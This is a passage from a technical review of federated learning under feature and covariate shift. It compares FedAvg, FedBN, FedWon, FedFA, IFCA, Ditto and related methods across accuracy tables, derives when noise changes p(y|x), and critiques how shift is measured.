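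The study divided four datasets among 30 clients, which trained for 40 rounds with ten local passes in each. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, are image datasets. Physionet and Covtype are tabular. Physionet contains heart recordings, with 120 features and 27 classes. Covtype contains plots of land, with 54 features and seven classes of forest cover, some much more common than others.

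Jimenez and colleagues produced feature skew in two ways. The first, as in NIID-Bench, adds noise that increases from client to client. The second, Hist-Dirichlet, leaves the examples unchanged. It sorts them into bins by their average feature values and uses a Dirichlet distribution to decide how much of each bin goes to each client. The table gives FedAvg's accuracy in per cent.

| Difference between clients | Hellinger distance | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Physionet | Covtype |
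|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 66.1 | 90.7 | 58.0 | 95.0 |
| | 0.25 | 65.9 | 90.4 | 57.7 | 92.1 |
| | 0.5 | 63.4 | 89.9 | 55.7 | 84.9 |
| | 0.75 | 58.9 | 88.2 | 50.9 | 77.6 |
| | 0.9 | 43.2 | 80.4 | 41.4 | 59.1 |
| Features, by reallocation | 0 | 66.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| | 0.25 | 66.1 | 90.6 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| | 0.5 | 66.3 | 90.8 | 57.9 | 94.9 |
| | 0.75 | 66.2 | 90.5 | 57.3 | 94.8 |
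| | 0.9 | 66.3 | 89.8 | 56.5 | 93.3 |
| Features, by noise | 0 | 66.1 | 90.7 | 58.0 | 95.0 |
| | 0.35 | 66.2 | 90.7 | 57.9 | 94.9 |
| | 0.75 | 66.2 | 90.5 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| | 0.9 | 65.8 | 90.6 | 29.4 | 50.0 |

Reallocation never lowers accuracy by more than 1.7 points, even at a distance of 0.9. Label skew lowers it by between 10 and 36 points at the same distance, and most of the loss occurs at the larger distances. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy falls by less than 3 points up to a distance of 0.5 and by more than 15 between 0.75 and 0.9.

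The paper describes this as a double threshold, at 0.5 and 0.75, but it tested only five levels, including these two, which is too few to locate a threshold so exactly. Accuracy on Covtype had already fallen ten points at 0.5. The results do support the broader claim that equal steps on this scale reduce accuracy by unequal amounts, so the loss at one level is a poor guide to the loss at the next.

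Jimenez and colleagues also tested what they call spatiotemporal skew, where clients hold data from different places or dates. They split a table of wildlife observations from the Serengeti by location and a table of 5G network traffic by date. As the skew increased from a distance of 0 to 0.9, the accuracy of FedAvg fell from 95.6% to 88.7% on the wildlife data and from 92.2% to 84.6% on the traffic data. They attribute the loss to labels, because separating places or dates also made the clients' label distributions differ, by a distance of 0.53 for the wildlife data and 0.49 for the traffic data.

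Differences in labels may not explain all of the lost accuracy. When the distance between dates in the traffic data rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the distance between labels rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet accuracy fell by another 2.5 points. Changes in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and labels, may also have lowered accuracy, but the evidence is weak because accuracy at a date distance of 0.5 varied by about 2 points between runs.

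The study concludes that label and spatiotemporal skew reduce accuracy most. In its table, however, noise at a distance of 0.9 lowered accuracy by 29 points on Physionet and 45 on Covtype, more than label skew did on either dataset. Noise made almost no difference on images. Jimenez and colleagues think this may be because convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, respond little to changes in single ones.

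Among the algorithms designed for dissimilar clients, MOON did best on tabular data with feature skew. It adds a term to local training that pulls a client's internal representation of each input towards the global model's. With reallocated data at a distance of 0.9, it reached 59.8% on Physionet, against 56.5% for FedAvg. This advantage seems to have little to do with shift, since MOON already led by 3.4 points at distance zero and trained for 100 rounds instead of 40.

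### Whether noise leaves $p(y|x)$ unchanged

Reallocation produces true covariate shift. Let $k$ be the client to which an example goes. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x, k) = \frac{p(k \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x)}{p(k \mid x)}.$$

If the choice of client for each example depends only on its input, then $p(k|x,y) = p(k|x)$, and these terms cancel in Bayes' rule, $p(y|x,k) = p(y|x)\,p(k|x,y)/p(k|x)$. Every client therefore has the same $p(y|x)$, however much their input distributions differ. Hist-Dirichlet assigns examples to clients using bins of feature values, so it meets this condition.

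Noise works differently because the model never sees the original input $x$. It sees $\tilde x = x + \varepsilon$, and for client $k$ the probability of a label is

$$p_k(y \mid \tilde x) = \int p(y \mid x)\, p_k(x \mid \tilde x)\, dx.$$

The term $p_k(x|\tilde x)$ is the distribution over original inputs $x$ that could have produced the noisy input $\tilde x$. It depends on how much noise the client added, so in general $p_k(y|\tilde x)$ does too.

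Suppose two equally common classes have inputs with means $+1$ and $-1$ and variance 1, and a client adds noise with variance $v$. The probability that an example with noisy input $\tilde x$ belongs to the positive class is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\tilde x/(1+v)}}.$$

At $\tilde x = 1$, the probability of the positive class is 88% without noise and 62% with $v = 3$. The relation between input and label has changed, but because the classes are equal in size, the best guess still depends only on the sign of $\tilde x$. One classifier can therefore serve both clients, though its confidence will be wrong for at least one of them. If nine in ten examples are positive, the best boundary is at $-1.1$ without noise and at $-4.4$ with it. An input of $-3$ should then be labeled negative at the client without noise and positive at the client with it, which is concept shift.

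Noise barely changes $p(y|x)$ when the classes lie far apart compared with the noise, because a noisy example then rarely lands where another class is plausible. This seems to be true of image data. A model that Jimenez and colleagues trained centrally on all the noisy data lost only 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST at the highest noise level. On the tabular datasets, central training also lost much more accuracy, falling from 63.7% to 29.0% on Physionet and from 95.6% to 68.5% on Covtype. The noise had probably blurred the classes together there, and since each client had a different amount of it, $p(y|x)$ would have differed between clients as well. In these experiments, noise therefore greatly reduced accuracy only on datasets where it probably no longer produced pure covariate shift.

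Comparing FedAvg with the central model helps separate the effect of noise from that of federated training. At the highest noise level, FedAvg did no worse than central training on Physionet, so dividing the data among clients cannot explain the collapse there. On Covtype, FedAvg scored 18.5 points lower than central training at that noise level, compared with less than 1 point lower without noise. Differences between clients therefore added a large loss on Covtype, although it may come from concept shift as much as from covariate shift.

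FCUBE keeps $p(y|x)$ the same across clients because one plane determines every label. In the handwriting data, $p(y|x)$ probably differs between clients, since one person's 1 can look like another's 7. Li and colleagues assume that $p(y|x)$ is the same in all three of their "feature skew" settings, but this is guaranteed only for FCUBE.

### Groups that see different subclasses

*Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (Brännvall, 2026) creates covariate shift on CIFAR-10 without altering the images. Clients predict the same broad labels but see different subclasses. For example, every client distinguishes vehicles from animals, but one group sees trucks and dogs while the other sees cars and cats. A truck counts as a vehicle for every client, so $p(y|x)$ is the same for any image that clearly shows its subject. It can differ for a blurred image that might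 be a truck or a cat, because each group has only one of the two.

Each group has five clients. Each client tests its model on new images from its own distribution, so a model trained on trucks and dogs is never tested on cats. The study compares several ways of using the other clients' data.

**Local training** uses none of them, while **FedAvg** gives every client the same global model.

**IFCA**, a clustered method, keeps one model for each group of clients without being given the group memberships. In each round, the server sends out all the models, and every client picks the one with the lowest loss on its own data and trains it. The server then averages the updates to each model separately. IFCA needs the number of groups in advance, and the experiment used the correct number.

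**Ditto** is a personalised method. Each client trains its own model with the FedProx penalty for moving away from the global model. Unlike in FedProx, the client keeps this model and sends the server a separate copy of the global model, trained in the ordinary way.

The **conditional model** is Brännvall's own proposal. All clients share one network, which receives 32 numbers describing the client along with each image. To compute these numbers, a client converts its images into feature lists with a fixed encoder, appends the labels, and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The numbers are the 32 largest eigenvalues, which are the variances along those directions. They enter the network just before its last layers, so the same image can lead to different predictions for different clients.

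As a reference, an **oracle** is given the true groups and trains a separate model on each group's combined data. The table gives the average accuracy on the clients' own distributions.

| Method | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.944 | 0.955 | 0.948 |
| FedAvg | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.923 |
| IFCA | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Ditto | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.961 |
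| Conditional model | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Oracle | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

FedAvg is 1.2 points more accurate than local training with two groups, but 1.2 points less accurate with three and 2.5 points less accurate with four. Covariate shift can therefore make a global model less accurate for its own clients than local training, though the loss is small compared with the loss under label shift. When Brännvall gave each group entirely different classes, the accuracy of FedAvg was 0.735 with two groups, 0.554 with three and 0.325 with five.

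The number of clients grows with the number of groups, from 10 to 20, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of clients rises. Some of the decline may therefore come from the added clients rather than from shift. The choice of test also favours local models, which would probably do much worse on subclasses they had never seen. FedAvg might win with four groups as well if the test included such subclasses.

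IFCA does no better than FedAvg with two or three groups. This would happen if nearly all clients picked the same model. They might well do so under covariate shift, because a model that recognises one group's vehicles also recognises another's fairly well, so the losses give little indication of which clients belong together.

The amount of data each client has affects accuracy about as much as the number of groups does. With two groups, Brännvall increased the number of clients per group from 5 to 100, which cut each client's data to a twentieth.

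| Clients per group | Local training | FedAvg | Ditto | Conditional model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| 20 | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 0.881 | 0.924 | 0.915 | 0.973 | 0.971 |
| 100 | 0.863 | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.972 | 0.974 |

FedAvg's lead over local training grows from 1 point to more than 5. Ditto starts ahead of FedAvg but falls behind because a personal model has to learn from the client's few examples. A hospital with little data may therefore benefit from a global model even if a hospital with more data on the same kinds of patients would do better without it.

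Brännvall trained the conditional model on centrally pooled data, not in federated rounds. Dividing the same images among more clients hardly changes the pool, so the model's flat accuracy line is expected and doesn't show that it is immune to the loss of data. The comparison also lacks an ordinary network trained on the same pool without the 32 numbers, so we cannot tell how much of the conditional model's lead over FedAvg comes from those numbers and how much from avoiding client drift.

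In one experiment, groups of clients held Fashion-MNIST images rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. FedAvg scored 0.789, local training 0.852 and the conditional model 0.895. The conditional model's 32 eigenvalues are computed directly from the pixels. These rotations only rearrange the pixels, and rearranging the columns of a dataset leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, so the eigenvalues carry no information about the rotation. They differ between groups only because each client holds a different random selection of images. The conditional model's gain may come from the network learning to use these chance differences to identify each client, or from central pooling.

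The same rotations applied to handwritten digits are not even covariate shift, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

All these results come from single runs. The paper reports that accuracy varies by less than half a point between runs, and its two experiments agree that closely for FedAvg and local training under covariate shift with two groups. But under label shift with two groups of five clients, the two accuracies reported for FedAvg are 0.735 and 0.709, a difference of 2.6 points. Gaps of about a point, such as those between FedAvg and local training with two and three groups, are therefore not reliable without repeated runs.

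### Three ways to measure the shift

Jimenez and colleagues measure feature skew by computing the Hellinger distance between clients' distributions of each single feature. This is easy to compute, but it can miss a complete separation between clients' data. In FCUBE, each client holds data from two opposite corners of a cube, so each coordinate is positive half the time and covers the same range for every client. Every single-feature distance is therefore zero, even though no two clients have data from the same region of the cube. A client using this measure to decide whether to join the federation would not detect that its data differ from the others'.

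Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, look at features jointly. They use about 259,000 patient records for predicting pancreatic cancer, with each US state as a client. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into 100 numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the record. They then fit one normal distribution to each state's compressed records and another to all the compressed records together, and compute the KL divergence between each state's distribution and the overall one.

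This measure detects the separation in FCUBE even without an encoder. Within one client, any two coordinates have a correlation of $+0.75$ or $-0.75$, but they are uncorrelated in the pooled data, and the divergence between the fitted normal distributions is 0.93. The true divergence is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, because each client fills a quarter of the cube at four times the pooled density. The fitted value is lower because it depends only on means and covariances. On real records, the measure also misses anything the encoder discards.

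It can also report a shift where there is none. Yu and colleagues show that with $n$ examples and $M$ dimensions, sampling error alone adds about

$$\frac{M(M+3)}{4n}$$

to the divergence in large samples. With $M = 100$, this is 0.26 for a client with 10,000 patients and 2.6 for one with 1,000. A small state would therefore look very unusual even if its patients were a random sample of the country. To check for this, they drew random samples of the same sizes from the fitted national distribution. These had much lower divergences than the real states, so the states do differ. The comparison does not establish covariate shift, however, because label shift would change the records too.

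The divergence also doesn't predict how much accuracy FedAvg loses. In simulations on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues shifted the means of the clients' feature distributions by amounts that correspond to divergences of about 1, 2.5 and 5. FedAvg's average accuracy on the clients' own data was 63.1%, 62.0% and 62.1%, far above the 46% to 47% that clients achieved by training alone. In the straight-line regression, however, a divergence of 2 multiplied the error by 17. On the patient records, FedAvg reached 70.1%, no better than the 70.4% from separate training.

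Maximum mean discrepancy has a closer connection with error. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are and that also defines a space $\mathcal H$ of functions with a norm. The discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference in average value that any function of norm 1 in this space can show:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{\lVert h \rVert_{\mathcal H} = 1} \left( \mathbb E_P[h] - \mathbb E_Q[h] \right).$$

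If the loss of every model is itself a function in $\mathcal H$, apart from a constant, then the discrepancy limits how much the loss can differ between the two distributions. Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet (2026), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, use this to decide how much weight one client should give to the data of each other client. Let $\hat R_\omega$ be the training loss with weights $\omega$, $\hat P_\omega$ the weighted mixture of all the clients' examples, and $R_1$ the true loss on the distribution $P_1$ of the client in question. Then

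$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_\theta \big|\hat R_\omega(\theta) - R_1(\theta)\big|\Big] \le R_\Theta\, \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{MMD}(P_1, \hat P_\omega)\big],$$

where $R_\Theta$ is the largest norm of any model's loss function. A model that exactly minimises the weighted training loss has an expected excess error on the client's own distribution of at most twice the left-hand side.

We can test the underlying inequality on the regression with clients A and B. We write each example as $z = (x, y)$ and use the kernel $(\langle z, z' \rangle + 1)^2$, which Fermanian and colleagues suggest for squared error. The discrepancy depends on the averages of $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$. Only two of these differ between the clients. The average of $x$ is $-1$ for A and $+1$ for B, and the average of $xy$ is $-4$ for A and $+4$ for B. The kernel gives both squared differences a weight of 2, so the discrepancy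 is $\sqrt{2 \times 2^2 + 2 \times 8^2} \approx 11.7$. The loss of A's line, $y = -2x$, has norm 5. The line's error on B can therefore exceed its error on A by at most 58, and the actual difference is 32. The bound is within a factor of two here, but only because we know the slope. Without a limit on the slope, it would be infinite, like the bound based on the discrepancy distance.

The theory also yields a rule for when to train alone. If the client has $n_1$ examples, the mixture must come within

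$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_1}{n_1}}$$

of the client's true distribution, where $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_1$ is the total variance of its data in the kernel's space. Otherwise Fermanian and colleagues recommend using local data only. The threshold shrinks as $n_1$ grows, so a client with plenty of data should accept less help from dissimilar clients. This agrees with the experiments on CIFAR-10, where FedAvg's advantage over local training was largest for clients with little data.

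The discrepancy in this bound compares inputs and labels together, so it can reflect label shift and concept shift as well as covariate shift, but it does not distinguish between them. It also does not capture differences that no function in the kernel's space can detect. These differences do not affect the error if the loss belongs to that space, but for a deep network we usually have no guarantee that it does.

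Experimenters can compute all three measures freely because they divided the data themselves. Real clients would have to disclose something about theirs.

| Measure | Differences it can miss | What each client shares |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance on single features | how features combine | a histogram of every feature |
| KL divergence between fitted normal distributions | anything beyond means and covariances, or lost by the encoder | its means and covariances, 5,150 numbers for 100 dimensions |
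| Maximum mean discrepancy | anything the kernel's functions cannot detect | averages of functions of its inputs and labels |

The KL divergence also requires a shared encoder, which the clients would have to train together or obtain elsewhere. Fermanian and colleagues warn that sharing the exact averages for the discrepancy would typically mean sharing all the raw data. Each client can instead average a fixed number of randomly chosen cosine functions, known as random Fourier features, over its examples and send only those averages. Using more functions makes the estimate more accurate but requires more communication. The method works for kernels that depend only on the difference between two examples. It does not cover the kernel in the regression example, which needs no approximation because five averages are enough.

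## Images from different sources: normalisation layers and feature augmentation

Photographs from two sources often differ in brightness or background even when they show the same objects. These differences are a particular problem for networks with batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of their inputs. When the server averages these statistics across dissimilar clients, the result may not match any client's images. FedBN addresses this by leaving the normalisation layers out of the average. FedFA varies the features during training so that the network depends less on their exact mean and spread.

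### A dark client and a bright client

A convolutional network turns an image into channels, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position. Batch normalisation rescales every channel:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance and uses them after training, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?* (Wang, Shi and Chang, 2023) describes how FedAvg averages $\gamma$, $\beta$, the running mean and the running variance across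 clients.

Suppose a channel records brightness. Client A's images have a mean of 0.2 and client B's have a mean of 0.8. Both clients have a variance of 0.01 and the same amount of data. During training, each client normalises with its own statistics, so the next layer receives values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The server then averages the statistics and gets a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. With these, A's images reach the next layer with a mean of $(0.2-0.5)/0.1 = -3$ and B's with a mean of $+3$, far from the values either client used to train that layer.

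The averaged variance is wrong even for the pooled data, because it ignores the distance between the clients' means. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*, use the correct formula, which for large samples is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left[\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu_{\text{pool}})^2\right].$$

Here it gives $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$. The pooled values then have mean 0 and variance 1, but neither client's values do.

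| Statistics in the layer | A's mean and standard deviation | B's mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The client's own | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Averages of the two clients' | −3 and 1 | +3 and 1 |
| Correct for the pool | −0.95 and 0.32 | +0.95 and 0.32 |

Batch normalisation also disturbs training. Each client's gradient depends on that client's mean and variance, so averaging the gradients does not give the gradient that pooled training would compute. Wang and colleagues prove that this can slow FedAvg and bias its result even with a single local step. Their remedy, FedTAN, has clients exchange statistics layer by layer, which adds about three exchanges per normalisation layer.

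### Local normalisation layers

*FedBN* changes FedAvg only by keeping each normalisation layer's $\gamma$, $\beta$, running mean and running variance on the client. The server averages the other parameters, the weights of the convolutional and fully connected layers. In the example, each client's normalisation layer now gives its images mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before applying the learned scale and shift, so the shared weights in the next layer work on similar inputs.

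Local normalisation helps if brightness differs only because of the camera. It is less obviously right under strict covariate shift, where the same input should get the same prediction everywhere. Suppose the channel records age, with means of 40 and 70 at two hospitals and a standard deviation of 10 at both, and that the risk of a disease jumps at 60. After local normalisation, the jump is at $+2$ in the first hospital and at $-1$ in the second, so the shared weights can't use one threshold for both. FedBN can correct this because $\beta$ is local too. With $\gamma = 1$, a $\beta$ that is higher by 3 at the second hospital aligns the thresholds, but the hospitals have to learn this difference from their own data.

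A related method, SiloBN, keeps the mean and variance local but shares $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so it cannot make this correction within the layer. In the *FedWon* experiments (Zhuang and Lyu, 2023), SiloBN did about as well as plain FedAvg, while FedBN did clearly better, so local statistics alone do not seem to explain FedBN's advantage.

*FedBN* also proves that the method has a higher guaranteed minimum convergence speed than FedAvg for a very wide two-layer network trained with one local step per round. The proof concerns training loss and does not guarantee accuracy on a target distribution.

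### FedBN on digits and brain scans

The main experiment in *FedBN* has five clients, each with digits from a different source. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street, USPS contains digits from envelopes, and SynthDigits contains digits drawn with computer fonts. MNIST contains plain handwritten digits, and MNIST-M puts them on coloured backgrounds. Each client has 743 training images and is tested on images from its own source. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five runs and includes a network trained centrally on all the images for comparison.

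| Source | Local training | FedAvg | FedProx | FedBN | Central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 65.3 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| USPS | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| SynthDigits | 80.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| MNIST-M | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| MNIST | 94.4 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| Average | 82.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 85.2 | 86.3 |

FedBN scores 8 points higher than FedAvg on SVHN and about 1 point higher on each of the other datasets. FedProx does no better than FedAvg, which suggests that keeping the clients' parameters close to each other does not address the problem.

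Central training produces a single model with one set of normalisation statistics, yet this model is on average a point more accurate than FedBN's five models. One model can therefore serve all the sources despite their differences, so most of FedAvg's shortfall must come from how it trains and combines the clients' models.

The benefit of FedBN also depends on how much data the clients have. With 74 images per client, accuracy on SVHN was 32.0% for FedBN, 23.7% for FedAvg and 12.1% for local training. With 7,438 images per client, the figures were 86.9%, 82.1% and 85.7%, respectively. With that larger amount of data, local training was the most accurate of the three on MNIST-M, at 93.3% against 91.4% for FedBN.

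For a medical experiment, *FedBN* used ABIDE, a collection of functional brain scans from people with autism and control subjects. The clients were four institutions, and the network classified each scan from the strength of the connections between brain regions.

| | NYU | USM | UM | UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 167 | 52 | 88 | 63 |
| Share with autism | 44% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| Local training | 58.0 | 73.4 | 64.3 | 57.3 |
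| FedAvg | 62.7 | 73.1 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| FedProx | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 64.5 |
| FedBN | 65.6 | 75.1 | 68.6 | 65.5 |

FedBN averages 68.7% here and FedAvg 67.8%. This is weak evidence for FedBN, because it did worse than FedAvg at UM and its accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2.9 points across runs. The share of participants with autism also differs between institutions, so the data contain label shift as well as any difference in scanners.

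### A target without statistics of its own

In FedBN, each client keeps its own normalisation layers, so the server has only the shared weights, not a complete model. A hospital that took part in training can use its own version, but no client has fitted normalisation layers to a validation set or a new population.

*FedBN* itself offers a workaround for this. The server averages the clients' $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the user of the model computes the mean and variance from unlabelled target data. On two sets of distorted MNIST digits that no client had trained on, the method's accuracy was 92.5% and 94.6%, compared with 91.3% and 93.6% for FedAvg. Its advantage over FedProx, the best alternative, was small, as FedProx reached 92.4% and 94.3%.

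The target sample can be fairly small. Chen and colleagues found that estimating each client's statistics from 128 random images, instead of all its images, lowered their method's score by only 0.13 points. Before testing a model on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, *FEAST* (2026) recomputes the statistics from 500 images held by the server and kept separate from the validation and test images. *SAFE* (2026), a method for reading brain signals, computes new statistics for every test batch instead.

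Re-estimation can cause misclassification when the labels shift too. Suppose a classifier labels a patient as ill if a normalised feature is above zero, and this works well when half the patients are ill. If a target batch contains only healthy patients, their values will be low, but normalisation moves the batch's mean back to zero. If the values are distributed symmetrically, half of these healthy patients are then classified as ill. *pFedBBN* (2025) addresses this kind of imbalance with a balanced version of batch normalisation. It reports higher accuracy than several federated methods on artificially corrupted CIFAR images.

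The other solution is to use layers that need no batch statistics. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance from all the features of a single image, and group normalisation does so within groups of channels. Neither stores statistics, so the global model is complete and works the same way on any target.

FedWon, the method of Zhuang and Lyu, removes normalisation of the features altogether and standardises the weights of each convolutional layer:

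$$\hat W_{ij} = \gamma\,\frac{W_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i \sqrt N}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ weights that feed output channel $i$, and $\gamma$ is a constant. Since $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ depend only on the weights, a dark image and a bright one pass through the same function.

Zhuang and Lyu compared the methods on images of digits and on two collections of images showing ten kinds of object. Office-Caltech has four sources, including a webcam and Amazon's online shop, and DomainNet has six styles, including paintings and quick drawings. Each client had images from one source. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

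| Method | Single global model | Digits | Office-Caltech | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | no | 83.1 | 66.3 | 42.9 |
| FedAvg, batch normalisation | yes | 86.5 | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| SiloBN | no | 86.5 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| FedBN | no | 88.4 | 71.4 | 46.8 |
| FedAvg, layer normalisation | yes | 87.1 | 61.8 | 36.7 |
| FedAvg, group normalisation | yes | 88.0 | 70.9 | 41.1 |
| FedWon | yes | 88.5 | 75.6 | 51.1 |

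Group normalisation recovers most of FedBN's gain on the first two datasets but little of it on DomainNet. FedWon equals or beats FedBN on all three with a single model shared by all clients, so clients with different images do not necessarily need different normalisation layers. FedWon needs weight standardisation to do this. When Zhuang and Lyu removed batch normalisation without standardising the weights, average accuracy on Office-Caltech was about 20 points lower. FedWon also limits the size of its gradients with a technique designed for networks without normalisation, which may account for part of its lead.

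### One hundred clients, five per round

In most of these experiments, every client takes part in every round. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues instead tested FedBN on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the server picked five at random each round. FedBN's average accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.72 for FedAvg, and its accuracy on the worst client was only 0.17.

They suggest that FedBN's local layers were out of date. A client updates its normalisation layers only when the server picks it, on average once in twenty rounds, while the shared weights change every round. This explanation is plausible. In a smaller test in which all five clients took part in every round, FedBN reached 0.51 and FedAvg 0.44, although FedBN trained for ten times as many iterations.

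However, both tests used label shift. In the larger one, 95% of each client's training images came from one class and 95% of its test images from another, so the client's stored statistics came mostly from a different class than the images it was tested on. The result is a good reason not to use FedBN when few clients take part, but it does not measure how FedBN handles covariate shift.

Zhuang and Lyu tested partial participation under feature skew more directly by dividing the five digit sources among 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. FedWon averaged 93.6% accuracy and FedAvg 91.1%. They left out FedBN because they consider it unsuitable for this setting, so how much accuracy it loses there is unknown.

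### Feature augmentation across clients

*FedFA* (Zhou and Konukoglu, 2023) keeps a single global model and aims to make it less sensitive to differences between sources. It treats the mean and standard deviation of a channel within one image as a description of the image's style. During training, it randomly varies this style at each chosen layer and leaves the label unchanged.

1. For every image in a batch, the client computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel. It then measures how much these two statistics vary from image to image.
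2. The client also keeps running averages of the two statistics and sends them to the server with its model.
3. The server measures how much the averages vary between clients. If $v_j$ is this variance for the mean of channel $j$, and there are $C$ channels, it computes the weight
$$g_j = \frac{C\,v_j/(1+v_j)}{\sum_{c} v_c/(1+v_c)},$$
and does the same for the standard deviation.
4. The client multiplies its own variance from step 1 by $1 + g_j$. The result sets the size of the random changes.
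5. The client draws a new mean and standard deviation for each channel from normal distributions centred on the image's own values. It rescales the channel to match them and continues training on the altered features.

The client applies the augmentation at random, with a probability of one half in the best-performing version, and never at test time. The extra messages are much smaller than the model, at 18 kilobytes compared with 99 megabytes for one of the networks.

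The weights $g_j$ average 1 across channels, so they make the random changes larger in the channels that differ most between clients, but they don't scale the changes to the actual distance between clients. In the example of the dark and bright clients, suppose the average brightness of an image has a standard deviation of 0.05 within each client. If every channel differs equally between clients, each weight is 1 and the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.07. Client A's images would need a change of 0.6 to look like B's, which will practically never happen. If brightness is the only one of 64 channels that differs, its weight is 64 and the standard deviation rises to 0.40, so a change of 0.6 is quite common. FedFA should therefore work best when the sources differ in only a few channels.

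Zhou and Konukoglu tested the method on Office-Caltech, DomainNet and prostate scans from six institutions, each with 32 to 46 training images. For the scans, the score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines of the prostate and is 100 for a perfect match. The table also includes two simpler versions of the method.

| Method | Office-Caltech | DomainNet | Prostate scans |
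|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| FedBN | 80.5 | 64.0 | 88.8 |
| Random changes of one fixed size | 78.6 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Changes based on the client's own variances | 79.5 | 63.7 | 87.8 |
| FedFA | 83.1 | 66.5 | 89.5 |

The best evidence for FedFA is the comparison between the last two rows, which differ only in whether clients use information about one another. Using that information adds 1.7 to 3.6 points. Random changes of a fixed size do not help, so the gain does not come from added noise alone. FedFA also had the highest average on sources left out of training.

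FedFA's lead over FedBN is less certain. Every score for the DSLR camera, one of the four sources in Office-Caltech, is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests a test set of only 32 images. FedFA's 9-point lead on this source would then be a difference of three images. Without this source, FedFA averages 80.6% and FedBN 80.3%. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Zhou and Konukoglu report scores only for the global model, and FedBN does not have one.

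### How the claims have held up

FedBN beat FedAvg in every comparison here in which all clients took part, but the margins varied widely. On Office-Caltech its lead was 7.8 points in the original paper, 5.1 in Zhuang and Lyu's experiments and 2.0 in Zhou and Konukoglu's. On DomainNet the leads were 6.4, 6.8 and 1.2 points, respectively. The lead was smallest where FedAvg was most accurate. The amount of training data may be one reason the margins differ, since the original experiments used only 62 images per client on Office-Caltech and 105 on DomainNet.

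The broader claim that federated learning should avoid batch normalisation has held up less well. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of normalisation on photographs with strong label skew, with ten clients in each round. Their method, hybrid batch normalisation, computes each client's statistics before local training begins, while all clients still have the same model. The server combines these statistics using the pooled formula, and during training each client mixes the result with the statistics of its current batch.

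| Normalisation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 69.6 | 43.4 | 24.0 |
| Group | 68.8 | 43.4 | 19.7 |
| Layer | 66.2 | 42.1 | 19.7 |
| Hybrid batch | 71.6 | 46.5 | 25.6 |

Plain batch normalisation did at least as well as group and layer normalisation, but it needed reasonably large batches. On CIFAR-100 with milder skew, its accuracy fell from 49.6% with 32 images per batch to 43.9% with two, while group normalisation stayed near 46%.

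Chen and colleagues also measured what each part of their method contributes. Replacing the pooled variance with a plain average lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, whereas computing the statistics while the clients' models were already changing lowered it by 6. The error from averaging, which was large for the dark and bright clients, was therefore minor here. This is expected under label skew, because all the photographs come from one collection and the clients' average brightness should be similar. These experiments do not include FedBN or FedFA, and they provide little evidence about clients whose images come from different sources.

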